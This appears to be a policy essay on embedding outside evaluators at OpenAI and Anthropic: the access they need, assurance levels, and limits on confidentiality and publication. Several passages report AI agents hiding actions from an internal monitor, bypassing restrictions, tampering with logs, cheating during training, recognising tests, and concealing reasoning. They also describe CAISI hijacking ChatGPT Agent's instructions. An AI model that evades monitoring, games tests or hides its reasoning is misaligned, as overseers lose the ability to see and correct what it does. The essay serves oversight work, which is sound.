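Arguments for embedding rely mostly on the fourth premise. Reviewers can request only what they know about, and employees know about more. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio. Some needs appear only during an investigation. For example, the team investigating the Hugging Face attack planned to spend two days at OpenAI but went back twice because the first data had gaps. The team, two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee, worked there for six days in total, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

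Deep remote access is a serious objection here. Almost everything at an AI company happens on computers, so an unexpected discovery is more likely to come from an old document or message thread than from something an evaluator sees in the office. A person at home who can search Slack, the code and the incident records will probably come across more than a person at headquarters who cannot. Both also face the same limit on their time. "Employee-level access means employee-level volume," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team of six to spend most of its capacity keeping up and to always leave something unreviewed.

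So the four premises make a good case for deep access with the freedom to follow a lead, but not yet for working onsite. Its advocates have to show that being onsite produces something that the same permissions would not produce remotely.

### What the building adds

Informal conversation may require someone onsite. Leicht wants a few people from an outside organisation to "sit in the cafeteria, sniff around logs and request conversations with executives". He thinks existing evaluators would be good at this because they already have a rapport with the safety teams, whereas employees would stop talking in a Slack channel if government staff joined it. Being onsite plausibly matters because an employee with a vague worry may mention it over lunch but would not book a call about it, and would be even less likely to write it down on a system the employer can read. Monitored laptops add to this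 problem for evaluators working from home, since the company may have a record of every exchange.

Whether these conversations happen depends mostly on whether staff feel safe. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. The rules for Apollo's team may also discourage casual talk. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. thezvi also quotes a rule that Apollo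 cannot publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that assessors may ask to speak to more employees and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally. That process is useful for publishing findings but will do little to reassure employees who are afraid to talk.

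Physical presence may also make the work faster. An evaluator who does not understand a log can ask the engineer at the next desk, get an answer in a minute and then ask a better question, an exchange that can take days by email. But a shared chat channel with responsive staff provides most of this benefit, and I know of no comparison that measures the difference. Presence can slow the work down if evaluators may read the material only during a short visit. Mother Jones notes that the Hugging Face investigators had so much to get through in their six days that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

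The most practical reason to work onsite is that some companies will not let certain material leave the building. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to study its internal monitoring system, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had the researchers accompanied onsite and that they used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". It also mentions a fear among AI companies that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. A company with that fear will give deep access only onsite. Even if the researchers learned nothing from the office itself, they might not have seen the code without going there.

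If a company trusted its secured laptops enough to drop the condition, this reason would mostly disappear. Informal conversation would remain a reason for presence, and it is harder to replace with software. I would therefore prioritize depth if a developer offered only depth or presence. I would value presence mainly where it gets staff talking or gives the evaluator access to records that would otherwise stay closed.

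### Seven claims and the evidence they need

How much onsite access matters depends on the safety claim. The table lists seven claims that developers make or that the public would like them to make.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Is remote work enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The model achieved this test score | The model, the tasks, the scoring method and transcripts that show whether it cheated | Yes |
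| The released model is the tested one | Release records, or a technical comparison of the two versions | Usually, if the developer provides access to the weights or a reliable proof |
| A safeguard works | Sustained attacks on the safeguard in the setting where the company uses it | Yes for a public product; an internal system needs deep access |
| The developer trained the model as it says | Training code, data, rewards and logs, and the people who ran the training | Only with deep access; otherwise the evaluator relies on attestations |
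| The company followed its own policy | Dated decisions, logs of what happened, and interviews with those responsible | Largely, with deep access; private conversations help |
| The company reported all incidents | Monitoring logs, incident records and employees willing to mention what is missing from them | Only in part; presence is most likely to help here |
| No undisclosed model exists | A full account of the company's computing hardware and what ran on it | No, and a desk at headquarters adds little |

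The claims in the first two rows are suited to ordinary remote testing and to the proofs and fingerprints that researchers are now developing. The third can also be tested largely from outside when the safeguard protects a public product. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and later attacked the released system. It found two new security flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. The team then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent's instructions and got past those protections about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that an attacker could then have controlled the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI did not need to be onsite at OpenAI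 for this work. The software that monitors the agents OpenAI uses internally is harder to test remotely because customers have no access to it.

For training, the usual substitute for access is a checklist of attestations. OpenAI completed one before it released GPT-5, and METR said that the answers increased its confidence that the test results were not misleading. Such answers are useful because an employee who signs a false statement takes a risk that one who stays silent does not. But an evaluator who can read the training code and reward records needs far fewer attestations. METR's new alignment assessment at OpenAI should come closer to that level of access for a single training run. OpenAI has agreed to provide checkpoints, samples of the model's behaviour in training and monitoring records from its largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards.

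The claim that a company followed its own policy is perhaps the one most suited to an auditor with deep access. Suppose the policy requires a named official to read the safety tests before approving every release. The auditor can compare the date of the approval with the dates of the tests, and then ask the official what they read. A remote auditor can do both if the company hands over the records and the official talks candidly. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments OpenAI announced in November addresses this question, although checking a company's practices against its commitments was central to Amodei's proposal in September.

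Claims about incidents are harder to verify because the auditor has to look for incidents that may be missing from the records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation, and a court may count differently. To test it, an evaluator would need a definition of an incident, the complete monitoring logs, and some way to learn about events that the monitors missed or that a manager decided not to record. Employees who are willing to talk are the only good source for those events.

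In the final row, even extensive access may create a false sense of completeness. For its study of Anthropic's pace, METR learned of three models from 2026 that the company had not released, under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and of another from 2022. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that Anthropic shared these names with METR but uses others internally. This was unusually open, but an auditor cannot tell from a list of secret models whether it is complete. To check, the auditor would have to add up the company's computing power and confirm that the declared work accounts for all of it. This is called compute accounting, and Brundage and colleagues consider it technically difficult. The chips are usually in distant data centres, so someone at headquarters would not notice an undeclared training run by looking around.

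### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who has seen a model only through an API and one who has spent two years examining a company's records might both write that they "found no significant problems". To help readers tell these statements apart, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who could expect more work if companies adopted the scheme, but the group also openly acknowledges how little the easier audits establish.

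AAL-1, "limited assurance", takes from a few weeks to a few months and covers one AI system. The auditors get API access to several versions of the model and to its chain of thought, and can turn the safety filters on or off. They also get written statements about training and a limited set of internal documents, and interview key staff about who is responsible for what. They accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. An audit at this level can reveal dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It will miss abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out, any difference between the documents and actual practice, and anything the company hides.

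At AAL-2, "moderate assurance", auditors spend months gathering their own evidence and use the company's statements mainly as a guide. They have "grey-box" access, a partial view of the system's internals, and see samples of training logs, records of the company's computing use, past incidents and the paperwork behind its decisions. They repeat some of the company's own tests, check that the model they examined is the one in use, and interview people across safety, security, policy and product. An AAL-2 audit can catch negligence and selective reporting of favourable results. Auditors assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, so they could miss a shadow system or a long-running concealment.

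AAL-3, "high assurance", is a multiyear engagement in which auditors can inspect the internals of every model and examine any system, process or decision. They follow safety-related internal communications continuously and review major training runs and releases as they happen. Funding must come from outside the company. With good compute accounting, such an audit should expose most concealment and any large undisclosed training run. Brundage and colleagues concede that a party that expected the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

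AAL-4, "very high assurance", is meant to convince a sceptic even if a company with ample resources is trying to deceive its auditors. Its methods draw on the verification of arms control treaties. Several teams that share no dependencies check the same facts. The computing infrastructure keeps logs that nobody can alter without leaving traces, and auditors take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Employees can earn bounties for revealing unaccounted computing power. A completely new method of evasion might still work.

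In January 2026 the paper recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That second group might include, for example, any company that had produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the previous year. The authors thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by early or mid-2026, with investment in methods and in protecting trade secrets. AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if heavy investment began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

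Onsite work has a small place in this scheme. At the lower levels, it is one way to protect sensitive material, alongside secured devices. An AAL-3 auditor who reviews decisions as they happen would effectively be an embedded evaluator, but could do much of the job remotely. The scheme explicitly requires visits only at AAL-4, where inspectors would interview staff and examine physical facilities, including hardware as well as files, with too little notice for the company to prepare. These inspections differ from the work of a resident team, whose whereabouts the company knows every day.

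The engagements of late 2026 each combine features of more than one level. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI has the duration and some of the records of AAL-2, but OpenAI's control over whom the team may meet is closer to AAL-1. METR's arrangement with Anthropic probably meets most of AAL-2 and includes some of AAL-3's continuous access, but METR has neither the authority nor the staff to examine everything. That may be enough for METR to tell the public whether Anthropic is careless. Amodei also wanted embedded evaluators to reassure rival companies that a developer was really slowing down, but even AAL-3 is not enough to reassure a rival that suspects cheating.

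## What access an onsite team needs

Deep access consists of many separate permissions, and a company can grant some while refusing others. An evaluator may be able to query every unreleased model but not see their training data, or may read the source code but have nobody to ask about it. When OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors in November 2026, it listed the internal resources they could use "based on what each evaluation needs", as quoted by ITPro. The list covers checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with the staff responsible. It omits internal messages and attendance at meetings where safety decisions are made, which an onsite team may also need.

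### What each kind of access lets an evaluator check

An onsite team first needs access to the developer's models, including any used internally but not released, with the filters off and the chain of thought visible. A series of checkpoints from one training run is also valuable, because it shows roughly when a behaviour appeared and what training came just before. Suppose the final model passes every honesty test but often remarks that it is probably being tested. If a checkpoint from two weeks earlier never made such remarks and failed a fifth of the same tests, the model may have learned to recognise tests without becoming more honest. Apollo Research also expects that testing the final checkpoint alone will not be enough to assess scheming, its term for an AI covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend.

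Apollo wants outsiders to assess whole training runs, and it intends to offer such assessments itself. They would draw on fine-tuning datasets (the example answers the model learned to imitate), reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks it practised on), reward signals (the scores it received) and rollouts (the transcripts of its attempts). With all of these, an evaluator can look for tasks in which cheating earned a higher reward than honest failure. Apollo would also examine how the developer responded to warning signs. If a model's transcripts stop showing deceptive reasoning late in a run, that is reassuring if engineers fixed the faulty task behind it, but not if they only penalised the model for writing it down.

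To examine behaviour outside training and tests, the evaluator needs logs of internal use, which record the commands that agents ran, the files they changed and the alerts that monitoring software raised. The evaluator also needs a large random sample of sessions that raised no alert, to estimate how much the monitor misses. If a reviewer reads 300 such sessions and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of bad sessions could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At a company whose agents run a million sessions a month, that could mean about 10,000 bad sessions a month. Agents may also tamper with the logs. In October 2026 METR warned about AI systems covering up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and urged developers to treat the tools that record agents' actions as security-critical infrastructure.

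Someone has to read the code that produces the logs to find out whether they are complete. METR and Redwood Research had access to internal code when they tested OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026, and CNA reports that they found an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from it. An evaluator with the training code can look up what the reward included. That would have helped in 2025, when Anthropic had to search its own records before it could correct its statement about training pressure on the chain of thought. METR's October 2026 standard for outside experiments on unreleased models, which Mother Jones quotes, also covers the company's simulation tools. An evaluator could use those to put a model back into a task from its training and change one detail to see whether it still cheats.

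Internal messages often explain why somebody made a decision, which code and logs rarely do, and they carry dates. If a developer says it learned of a fault in September, a June thread in which engineers discuss the fault would prove it wrong. Companies probably have more reason to refuse access to messages than to anything else on this list, since the same channels contain personnel matters, legal advice and plans for future products. Employees who know that outsiders can search their messages may also take awkward discussions elsewhere. A company could limit the exposure of confidential material by opening only the channels on safety, training and incidents, provided that the evaluators can see the names of the channels it keeps closed.

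Interviews help evaluators interpret the written evidence and can lead them to records they would not have requested. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters. Privacy matters because an engineer will talk less freely about a manager's decision to skip a test if the manager or someone from the legal department is on the call. Evaluators also need to choose whom they interview, because the company could otherwise steer them towards people who know little about the problem.

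Evaluators need computing power as well as permission to run experiments. Fine-tuning a checkpoint or running it through thousands of simulated tasks takes a lot of it, and only the company can supply it for a model whose weights never leave its servers. Evaluators also need computing power if they use AI agents to read transcripts. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had agents do much of its analysis, and one member, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that their output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reports. With more computing power, a team could have several agents read the same transcripts separately and then check their disagreements by hand, though this would not catch a mistake that all of them make.

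An evaluator who attended the meetings where safety decisions are made would learn what the decision makers knew when they approved a training run or a release, and which objections they heard and set aside. Minutes often omit both. As a modest step in this direction, OpenAI intends to give Transluce information in early 2027 about how the results of its alignment evaluations inform release decisions, according to an announcement quoted by thezvi. An explanation afterwards is weaker evidence than hearing the discussion. But an evaluator who stays silent in the meeting may seem to have endorsed the outcome, and one who speaks up will later have to judge a decision they helped make. The best compromise seems to be for the evaluator to attend as an observer, receiving the papers in advance but taking no part in the discussion.

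### Three arrangements compared

Evaluators first worked onsite on short, specific jobs. Early in 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring and securing its own agents. METR thought the exercise was useful for finding vulnerabilities and for working out how best to embed outside evaluators, and hoped to do more like it (METR, 2026). OpenAI hosted a similar exercise with METR and Redwood that summer. It also let Greenblatt and two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, onto its premises for the six-day Hugging Face inquiry. According to their statement in beSpacific, they focused mostly on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July.

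In the autumn, Anthropic gave one organisation broad access that it intends to be permanent, while OpenAI gave four organisations access for particular questions. The table compares these arrangements with the summer exercise at OpenAI, using the terms reported by CNA, Reuters, Mother Jones and thezvi.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
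|---|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Announced 15 October 2026 | Agreements signed 16 November 2026 |
| **People** | Two, one from each organisation | Six | Six from Apollo; in many cases OpenAI approves each team member |
| **Duration** | Three weeks | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce; METR's first phase covers one training run |
| **Systems** | Internal code and documentation, for a test of agent monitoring | Internal tools and systems roughly equal to those of the risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and records, which differ by assessor |
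| **Staff contact** | Some technical staff; OpenAI had both researchers accompanied onsite | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with alignment colleagues | Researchers whom OpenAI selects or approves, for Apollo and Transluce |
| **Exclusions** | OpenAI's devices could not leave the premises | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack; from Apollo, also material OpenAI withholds for feasibility, security or intellectual property reasons |

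The four assessors in the last column have very different jobs. Apollo will examine four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems, the behaviour they flagged, and records of staff interventions in training. It has also promised computing power for independent tests. Apollo will therefore have most of the evidence it needs to examine these claims, but not internal messages or a free choice of interviewees.

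Transluce will assess whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and broad enough. It will see the tests, relevant results and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The two organisations then intend to spend about eight weeks working on a wider range of models. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's monitors may have missed. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of the monitoring system, but have not settled its scope. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. Its researchers will follow training runs and help find faults, mainly to help OpenAI's staff.

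### Anthropic's tiers and exclusions

METR is the only organisation with employee-level access at Anthropic. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluator, according to Reuters. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Third-tier evaluators also get employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those of the second tier.

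SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving it wider access afterwards. Accenture, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, is taking part through its AI business, Faculty. The planned work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Anthropic says its partnerships other than the one with METR are at an early stage and involve more limited access, so calling an evaluator "embedded" doesn't mean it has broad access. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

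Reports of the METR agreement differ on how it restricts customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. The fuller Reuters account describes them as off limits to METR. CNA, in an earlier version, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* say instead that Anthropic may remove them from METR's publications. The difference matters because, under the second description, METR may be able to read some of this material and rely on it, even if the public never sees the details.

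All three exclusions have understandable reasons. Customers have not agreed to let METR read their conversations, and a company that shows legal advice to an outsider can lose the right to keep it out of court. Architecture is mainly a trade secret, and a rival could learn at least as much from it as from the training details Anthropic already withholds from the public. An unnamed person familiar with the labs' past dealings told Reuters that disputes arise because such information can also be relevant to a model's risks.

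A model's architecture is relevant to risk. In its four-company pilot, METR used architectural information to judge how much the models could reason without writing anything down. If a new design allowed more hidden reasoning, monitors that read the chain of thought would catch less, and an evaluator who knew nothing about the design might keep trusting them. Anthropic could address most of this concern by attesting to how much reasoning the model can do unseen, without handing over the full design. I worry more about legal privilege. Companies often have lawyers direct their inquiries into serious incidents, and a broad claim of privilege could keep those records from METR. METR should at least know which incident files Anthropic has withheld as privileged.

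### Who sets the scope

Employee-level access gives evaluators a broad set of permissions with some things removed, while scoped access gives them only what seems necessary to answer a particular question. If evaluators with employee-level access come across something unexpected, they can usually go and look. Those with scoped access have to ask for more, and may have to explain why before they know whether the lead is any good.

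The phrase "employee-level" is still vague, because few employees of a large company can see everything in it. Anthropic compares METR's access to that of its risk assessment teams, who need to see more than most employees do. An engineer on a single product also has "employee-level" access, but it would be much narrower.

OpenAI gives several reasons for scoping access. It wants to match access to each assessment's needs, since some investigations require long onsite work with sensitive systems while others concern released models or public documents. It also says, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that its rules balance deep access against security, confidentiality, oversight, and the independence and integrity of the assessments. The security concern is reasonable. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible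 infrastructure, although it believed they had reached no sensitive information. But security and the fear of leaks to rivals are better reasons to control devices and documents than to limit conversation, because the assessors already handle unreleased models and training data.

A narrow scope can help the evaluators too, since a team with one question and all the relevant records may produce a firmer answer than a team without a specific question. Apollo's framework for embedded evaluations is built around specific claims, so a scoped pilot suits its method. Even so, Apollo Research's *About Apollo* page lists a post of 8 November on the "persistent, deep access" that embedded evaluators need to verify such claims, while the pilot the company signed up for eight days later lasts four months.

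OpenAI says that each engagement begins with an agreed scope, but it has the stronger negotiating position because it knows what lies outside the proposed boundary and the evaluator mostly does not. The evaluator can decline the work, but then learns nothing. OpenAI limited the first phase of METR's engagement to a single run, within which METR will set its own priorities and decide which searches and experiments to pursue. That division is sensible as far as it goes, but examining one run would not reveal a problem that arose only in a smaller run, even if staff had used the resulting model heavily inside the company. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the scope is "less expansive" than that proposal.

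### The dispute over Altman's pledge

Many safety researchers thought the November agreements fell well short of the employee-like access that Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes", that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read internal Slack. She found it absurd to call someone an employee if they could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

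Others objected to the length and purpose of the assessments. thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators and the questions they would study, but described the agreements as short-term pilots and complained that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's part "extremely narrow", but thought the collaborations were reasonable, and worth having if OpenAI treats them as a first step towards broader ones.

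The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October went further. They saw the announcement as a retreat from Altman's promise and argued that its structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week there. Altman had already made the commitment in public, and nobody had a good answer when Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three have their own dispute with OpenAI, but the limits they object to appear in the published terms.

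Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the assessors would see some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use, chosen for their importance to "key, relevant and timely safety claims". OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila said in a statement to NPR that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. OpenAI also says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that this is only the first phase.

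The announcement linked the agreements to the White House Accord and, as thezvi notes, did not mention Altman's September pledge. The agreements may well satisfy the Accord, which does not mention employee-level access. Altman's pledge was more demanding, and OpenAI had not met it by the end of November. He set no deadline, so it is too early to say he has broken his word, but "employee-like" cannot reasonably describe an assessor who needs the company's involvement before a serious conversation with an unapproved colleague.

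The most serious gap is that no assessor checks whether OpenAI keeps its own commitments. The other gaps matter less because OpenAI can renew a short pilot, and METR can learn a lot about one training run without reading Slack, since most of the evidence is in checkpoints and rollouts. Extending Apollo's work beyond four months would not provide the missing check, because Apollo studies what the models do and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI would have to give an assessor the job of checking its commitments, with the right to compare them with its records and to question the people who made the decisions.

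## Confidential information and the right to publish

When a developer lets evaluators in, it must decide what information they may take with them and what they may publish. Developers usually want tight limits on both. Some of their reasons are good, but the limits can prevent readers from checking the evaluators' conclusions.

### What each side can lose

A developer's most valuable secrets are often ideas. An evaluator who understands a new model architecture could explain it to a rival in a few minutes without copying a file, so locked laptops offer little protection. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds architectural details from METR's embedded team because it fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. However, Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes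 justify it.

Six evaluators add very little to this danger, because developers already employ thousands of people, many of whom know such secrets, and some of whom, like Jacob Coxon, move between competitors. However, an evaluator may move between competitors for years, while an employee who changes jobs usually does so once. Evaluators could also reveal a secret by accident, for example by asking one company a question that only makes sense to someone who has seen another company's training code.

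Security details are dangerous to publish because they can help attackers. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring of its agents in the summer of 2026, they found a potential way for the agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions, according to CNA. Anyone who read the full method before OpenAI fixed the flaw could have exploited it. OpenAI says it has since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood have not verified this. Delaying publication is usually enough for flaws of this kind, because the description is much less useful to an attacker once the flaw is fixed.

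Customers' conversations may contain medical or business secrets, but outsiders can sometimes study them without reading them. In one Anthropic pilot, the data and the computation stayed on Anthropic's servers, so outside researchers never saw the raw conversations. This works well for finding patterns across many conversations but badly for checking whether the model deceived a particular user, which requires someone to read what the model wrote.

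Lawyers worry about evaluators' notes as well as privileged documents. An outsider's notes of a frank conversation with an engineer may have no legal protection, and someone suing the company could try to obtain them. A company facing a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI over its agents' behaviour therefore has a reason to keep evaluators away even from material that would be of no use to a rival.

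If evaluators cannot disclose their findings, the public may be worse off than if no evaluation had taken place. The company can truthfully say that independent experts have examined its models, and many readers will take the experts' silence for approval. The company also has less reason to fix a problem that nobody outside will hear about. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic had since become more open in negotiations. The same month, METR proposed that developers allow timely publication and let evaluators disclose any redactions and any limits on their access.

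### Keeping secrets inside the evaluator

Company devices that stay on the premises, which OpenAI required in the summer, prevent most theft of documents. Apollo Research's team also has to work on OpenAI's equipment and keep a record of formal conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). However, evaluators then write down their doubts about a company on a machine that the company controls. Unless the company promises not to look, they have to assume that it could read their drafts. They also cannot easily show a puzzling log to a colleague at their own office.

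The evaluator can also separate its own teams. Clubic reports that METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work. This makes secrets less likely to spread through METR, but it also prevents the colleagues who know Anthropic best from checking the team's reasoning. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so each additional division leaves a small group on either side.

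METR had a system for handling secrets before it sent anyone to work permanently at Anthropic. METR says its staff assign information to one of six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and mark documents and Slack channels with the level as a prefix. For the most restricted information, only the researchers directly involved in evaluating an unreleased model know about the model, and they use an animal codename such as "playful-panda" even among themselves. Only they can see the model's answers, and they keep a secret copy of the analysis code for each evaluation.

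New METR staff practise answering awkward questions in live mock interviews. METR also warns them that they can reveal a secret without telling anyone, such as by putting it in the title of a calendar event that appears on a meeting-room screen, or by betting on a public prediction market about something they know privately. Even confirming that METR does not have access to a particular model can help an outsider work out which models it can access.

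The same logic restricts what METR's staff can say about AI companies. They may comment only on the basis of public information, so an employee who has seen an unreleased model with a certain ability cannot correct a journalist who says that no such model exists. Staff should also avoid sweeping claims, such as that no developer has a model close to that ability. If a researcher made such claims when they were true and went quiet when they were false, listeners would soon learn what the silence meant. The public therefore loses some well-informed commentary.

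A stricter measure would bar evaluators from working at a competitor for a set period, perhaps a year. This would do more than codenames to protect ideas that evaluators remember. But few people can do this work, and someone who had seen only one company would find it hard to tell whether its practices were unusually careless. It would be better to apply the rule only to those who have read the most valuable secrets, such as a model's architecture.

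### Two security incidents at METR

A small evaluator that holds a developer's secrets may be easier to steal from than the developer itself. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from spring 2026 in enough detail to show how each happened.

In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app the researcher had built largely with AI. A flaw in the app silently switched off its login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its API key. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key for roughly $600,000 worth of usage on public models, which the developer had been giving METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use huge numbers of tokens and produce many spurious errors. The key had no spending limit.

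In May, METR learned from a tip-off that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly for access to frontier models. The hackers tried to phish staff, attacked METR's login systems and used agents to search for weaknesses. During the same period, METR accidentally left a database open to queries through its public transcript viewer. The database was supposed to hold only material from public models, but it also contained some sensitive model output. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had probed the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or read any private data. METR had taken the entry point down early in the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug.

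METR believes that attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public applications from its internal systems. It had already earned a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which covers the design of an organisation's controls on a given date but not whether staff follow them in the months afterwards. The March incident began when a researcher put a METR credential on a personal server, a kind of lapse that a Type I audit can easily miss.

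METR places architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents in its most sensitive category of company data, and neither incident exposed any of it. But an embedded team may handle some of this information every day. The incidents are therefore a good argument for keeping such material on the developer's own machines, even though this inconveniences the evaluators. They provide little evidence about how far a developer can trust the evaluators, since in both cases the threat came from strangers.

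### Managed access

Arms control negotiators faced a similar conflict between secrecy and inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows one member state to demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another. The site may be a military base or a chemical factory with trade secrets. Under the treaty's rules on "managed access", the inspectors and the inspected state negotiate what the inspectors will see and in what form.

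The treaty lets the state, for example, remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. The state can limit the analysis of a sample to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists and their breakdown products, so the inspectors learn nothing about the factory's other products. It can also ask the inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose. In exceptional cases it can admit only individual inspectors to a particular part of the site.

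In return, a state that refuses full access to part of the site must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in some other way. For example, a factory that wants to keep a reactor's design from competitors could cover the reactor and let inspectors take a sample from its outlet pipe. The inspectors then report what they found and how much access and cooperation they received.

AI developers could use the same approach. A company that refuses to show its model's architecture to a whole team could show it to one evaluator who has agreed not to work for a competitor for a year. That evaluator would tell the others only how much the model can reason without writing anything down. To protect customers, the company could run the evaluator's search on its own servers and return only the number of matching conversations. Anthropic is willing to share architecture in important cases,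 which is partway to this approach, but it decides which cases are important. Managed access would also require it to offer the evaluators another way to answer their question whenever it refused access.

The comparison has its limits. Chemical inspectors have lists of chemicals to look for, so they can use a machine that shows only whether one is present. Evaluators at an AI company often do not know in advance what they are looking for, which makes it much harder to design a test that protects everything else. The treaty also lets states protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but an AI company's secret may itself be the evidence of danger, as when a new architecture lets a model hide more of its reasoning. And no state requested one of these short-notice inspections in the treaty's first 25 years, so its most demanding form of managed access has been largely untested.

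### Who decides what the public reads

Four recent engagements gave evaluators quite different rights to publish. The table uses terms reported by CNA, Reuters, Clubic and thezvi. It also uses METR's summary of its redactions, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

| Engagement | What the public gets | What the company can remove | What the evaluators can say about removals |
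|---|---|---|---|
| **METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026** | A broad summary; OpenAI received the full 61-page report | Sensitive information | They cannot disclose the redactions independently |
| **METR's study of Anthropic's pace, November 2026** | METR's overall conclusions and some of the evidence | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether the findings depend on it to a significant degree |
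| **METR's embedded team at Anthropic** | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with no veto for Anthropic | Passages in narrow categories agreed in advance | Whether they think the cuts are excessive, without revealing the content |
| **Apollo at OpenAI** | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions | How the cuts affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

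The terms of the summer exercise served the public least. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of its findings, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, but readers have no good way to judge how much is missing or whether it matters. A private report was reasonable for most of the results, since the aim was to find flaws in a security system and help OpenAI fix them. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

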